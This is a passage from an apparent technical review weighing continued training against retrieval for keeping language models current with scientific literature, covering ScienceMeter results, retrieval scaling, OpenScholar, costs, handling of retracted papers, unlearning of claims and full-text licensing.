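ScienceMeter, an evaluation framework from 2025, compares training with looking papers up. It contains 5,148 triplets from ten fields, each made of an earlier paper, a new one and a future one. The unit of knowledge is a scientific claim rather than a name or a date, and the model judges claims in one task and writes them in the other. An ideal update would preserve what the model knew about the earlier papers, teach it the new ones and help it anticipate the future ones.

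The framework separates two kinds of failure. After an update, a model that knew a drug lowers blood pressure might confidently state that the drug raises it, which is distortion, or might no longer be sure, which is loss. Distortion is worse because the reader gets no warning. The boundary between them is blurred, though, because one of the three confidence measures uses GPT-4o to judge whether an answer sounds confident, and its judgments agreed with those of human evaluators only 76 per cent of the time.

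The researchers tested five ways of updating Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B with the abstracts of new papers, using LoRA for all the training. The best methods preserved 85.9 per cent of old knowledge, acquired 71.7 per cent of the new and anticipated 37.7 per cent of future claims. Each of these figures uses whichever method was best for each model and task. No single method achieved all three, as the averages over both models and both tasks show (in per cent, for computer science papers).

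| Update method | Old claims preserved | New claims acquired | Future claims anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT on the new abstracts | 78 | 44 | 19 |
| CPT, then SFT on questions | 83 | 46 | 22 |
| SFT on questions first, then CPT | 74 | 51 | 23 |
| New paper in the prompt | 56 | 66 | 36 |
| CPT and SFT, plus the paper in the prompt | 55 | 61 | 32 |

Putting the new paper in the prompt was the best method for teaching new claims but nearly the worst for preserving old ones. Most of the losses were in the writing task, where Llama preserved 14 per cent of the old claims and distorted 62 per cent. In that task the prompt contained the new paper even when the question was about the earlier one, so the model probably wrote about the wrong paper. A real retrieval system would have searched for the earlier paper. But the test also skipped the search and always supplied the right new paper, which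 makes retrieval look better at teaching new claims than it would be in practice.

When judging claims, the larger model did better with the paper in its prompt, while the smaller one did better after training. OLMo 2 32B preserved 99 per cent of its old knowledge with the paper in the prompt, against about 89 per cent after any of the three kinds of training, and acquired 58 per cent of the new claims, against at most 20 per cent from training. Llama 8B preserved 69 per cent of its old knowledge with the paper in the prompt and 86 per cent after continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It also acquired more new claims by training, 64 per cent against 43. The researchers think smaller models are more easily distracted by irrelevant text in the prompt. When writing claims, however, even the 8B model acquired more from the prompt, 84 per cent of the new claims against at most 56 per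 cent from training. Distortion was about three times as common as loss in the writing task.

When tested on judging claims after the CPT and SFT update, Llama 8B preserved almost the same share of old claims in medicine and biology (85.7 per cent in each) as in computer science (86.3 per cent). However, it learned far fewer new claims in medicine and biology than in computer science.

| Field | New claims acquired (per cent) | Future claims anticipated (per cent) |
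|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Biology | 21.5 | 29.3 |
| Medicine | 15.4 | 26.3 |

Medicine had the lowest acquisition of any field, so the main results probably overstate what training on abstracts would teach a medical model. Preservation was lower in fields whose papers attract more citations (correlation −0.71, though across only ten fields). The researchers take higher citation counts as a sign of faster change. Acquisition depended little on how often a field's rare terms appeared in a large pretraining corpus.

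Starting from a specialised model did not help much either. HoneyBee, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for materials science, learned 18.2 per cent of the new claims in its own field, compared with 15.5 per cent for the general Llama 3.1 8B. But it retained 62.6 per cent of the old claims, compared with 72.0 per cent for Llama. HoneyBee's base model is an older Llama, which may explain part of the difference.

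### How much training an index can replace

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, measured how far an index can stand in for pretraining. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They put other text from the same collection into indexes of different sizes and gave the models the five best passages for each question. The nine tests covered general knowledge, school science and everyday reasoning. Retrieval lowered the loss on the right answer by an amount that the team fitted with

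gain = C × N^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the index, all in billions. The other letters are constants fitted for each test. On seven of the nine tests δ and ζ were positive, so smaller models and those with less training per weight gained more. The logarithm makes the benefit of a larger index level off. With the fitted value of η, expanding the index from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens raises the gain by only about a fifth. In the measurements themselves, an index with one token per weight already gave a median of 91 per cent of the largest gain.

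One token per model weight is a poor guide to the size of a literature index. Singh and colleagues' questions mostly concern things that many web pages mention, whereas a result about a rare mutation may be in only one paper, which the index must include. For a model with 7 billion weights, one token per weight would cover about 2.5 million full papers, a small fraction of PubMed.

The pattern reversed for accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval. In small models, retrieval raised the probability of the right answer but did less to put it ahead of the wrong ones. This fits ScienceMeter's finding that the 32B model made better use of a paper in its prompt.

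Singh and colleagues also estimated how many pretraining tokens each token in the index could replace. An index was a poor substitute for training in models that had seen fewer than about 5 training tokens per weight (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 6.4). Above that threshold, each indexed token replaced several training tokens. Current open models have seen far more than 5 tokens per weight. But the experiments stopped at 150, and even an index that replaces many training tokens can add little to a model that already answers most questions correctly.

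An index helped even when it contained only text the model had already trained on. In the models with 728 million weights or more, such an index gave 72 to 92 per cent of the gain from an index of unseen text. A literature system should therefore index papers from before the model's knowledge cutoff as well as newer ones.

### A literature system: OpenScholar

General assistants often cite irrelevant work or invent sources, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, helped to build OpenScholar as an alternative. OpenScholar searches passages from 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations, then criticises and revises the draft. Asai, He and colleagues first described the system in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, which Nature published in February 2026 as *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*.

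OpenScholar, a system that answers by searching an index of papers, was tested on 2,967 questions written by experts in several fields. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented 78 to 90 per cent of its citations when it answered from its weights, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Connecting GPT-4o to OpenScholar's index and search raised its correctness by 12 per cent. Experts preferred the combined system's answers to those written by other experts 70 per cent of the time. The figure was 51 per cent for OpenScholar-8B, a smaller open model fine-tuned for the task, and 32 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

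Preferring an answer does not show that it is correct. GPT-4o is two years old, so the gap is probably smaller for current assistants, many of which search the web. According to Nature Asia (2026), the developers say such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis. An index of open-access papers also leaves out everything behind a paywall.

### Cost and speed

Singh and colleagues estimate the computation for training a language model at 6 × its weights × tokens, and for building an index at 2 × the embedding model's weights × tokens. If both models have 8 billion weights, training once on the 4.4 billion tokens that a year of full biomedical papers might contain takes three times as much computation as indexing them.

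Retrieval also takes extra computation for every question, because the model has to read the passages. With five passages of 900 tokens, this would use up the computation saved by not training after roughly 2 million questions. A small research group will never ask that many, but a public service might. The estimate understates the computation needed for training, since a model learns few of a paper's facts from one reading, and training on many rewritten versions multiplies the computation. Storage is a smaller concern. Singh and colleagues estimate that a 20-billion-token index takes about 4 gigabytes, plus up to 80 for the text.

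A new paper can be added to a search index the day it appears, while updating the weights requires a training run and new tests. Retrieval also doesn't cause the forgetting described earlier, because it leaves the weights unchanged, though the retrieved passages can still distract the model on a particular question.

### Retracted and corrected papers

Models may have trained on a paper long before a journal retracts it for fraud or serious error. The training data may contain the paper, news stories about it and articles that cite it, while the retraction notice is short and may appear only once. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had drawn wide attention, and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them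 at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

| Model | Retracted papers identified |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18 per cent) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16 per cent) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12 per cent) |

All three models recognised the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so their weights did contain some information about retractions. Their explanations were often wrong. Gemma attributed the withdrawal of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper misreported where its materials came from and how the team had processed its data. Many wrong answers stated that the supplied text contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests that the models relied on the abstract instead of what they had learned in training, so a different prompt might draw out more. False alarms were rare, with 55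 in about 49,000 answers about unretracted full articles.

Developers could try to remove a discredited claim from a model's weights by unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim and split them into two sets with different wording. They then trained a model to stop giving the answers to one set and checked whether it also stopped giving the answers to the other. If the training removed the claim itself, scores on both sets should fall.

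Gradient difference, like the gradient ascent in the protein experiments, raises the loss on unwanted answers while lowering it on answers to keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answers as examples of what not to write, and the version used here also trained on answers to keep. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the originals and the score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

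| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Same claims, other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, unchanged | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, NPO | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

In the first three attempts, scores fell by 17 to 43 points on the trained questions but by less than 10 on other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress the wording, not the claim. Llama with NPO is an exception, but it lost almost 14 points on MMLU. Its score of 12.8 on the other questions is also low, since some are true-or-false or multiple-choice, where guessing would do better. The model may have learned to avoid the right option or stopped answering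 in the expected form, and neither would mean that it forgot the claim.

An operator can delete a retracted paper from an index in seconds, or replace a corrected one with the new version, but someone has to check for retractions and corrections. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 on how literature tools handled 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers and Retraction Watch, a database of withdrawn papers, and cited 5 when the test was repeated.

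Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in the summer of 2025. A tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it had been retracted got no credit. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on databases that their operators do not regularly update from PubMed.

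Results also vary with the paper. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by the librarian Tay, reports that ScholarQA flagged a single well-known retraction, although it had missed most of those in the other test. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), ChatGPT based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and 1 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was not necessarily more careful, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question was about.

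It may be safer to keep a retracted paper in the index, with the retraction notice at the top of every passage, than to delete it. A model that trained on the paper can still repeat the claim from its weights, and if the paper is deleted, the search will find nothing to contradict the claim. The notice puts a warning in the prompt. In Thelwall's larger test, three articles happened to have "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and the models, given the full text, recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers.

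### Licences for full text

Both training and retrieval need the text of the papers, and abstracts leave out most methods and results. Thelwall looked for a large collection of full articles covering all fields to use as his comparison set and found none. PubMed Central's open-access collection is perhaps the largest useful one, but it focuses on biomedicine, so biomedical teams are better placed than most. Even MDPI and Frontiers, whose journals are almost entirely open access, do not let outsiders copy their complete websites, and Thelwall had to get MDPI's permission to download its articles.

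A subscription that lets a hospital's staff read a journal may not allow the hospital to train a model on it or store it in an index, so a team should check both. A retrieval system copies passages from its index into prompts and may show them to users, and Singh and colleagues warn that this can make copyrighted text more directly accessible. But if a licence ends, the operator can delete that publisher's papers from the index, whereas nobody has a dependable way to remove them from a model's weights, as the unlearning experiments show.

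### Combining the two

Training a model on a field's literature and also letting it search can work worse than search alone. In ScienceMeter, models that had already trained on the new abstracts did no better with the paper in the prompt than the original models did, and often did worse. Training can also make a model worse at interpreting text it is given. In Laï-king and Paroubek's test, biomedical models judged trial abstracts less accurately than the general models they came from. A team that adapts a model for use with retrieval should therefore compare it with the unadapted model, with the retrieved passages in both prompts.

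Another approach is to train the model to search and read well instead of teaching it the facts, as with OpenScholar-8B. The two reinforcement-learning methods in *Med-R³* trained models to search for medical information. These skills stay useful when the literature changes, so the weights need updating less often than the index.

Continued pretraining is still useful when the general model lacks the background to understand the papers, as with a small model working in German. A modest run can teach it the terms and phrasing, and the index can supply doses, trial results and anything published since the cutoff. Guidelines are worth both training on and indexing, because there are few enough to rewrite for training, and having the current edition in the index lets the model quote a recommendation and its date instead of recalling an older version.
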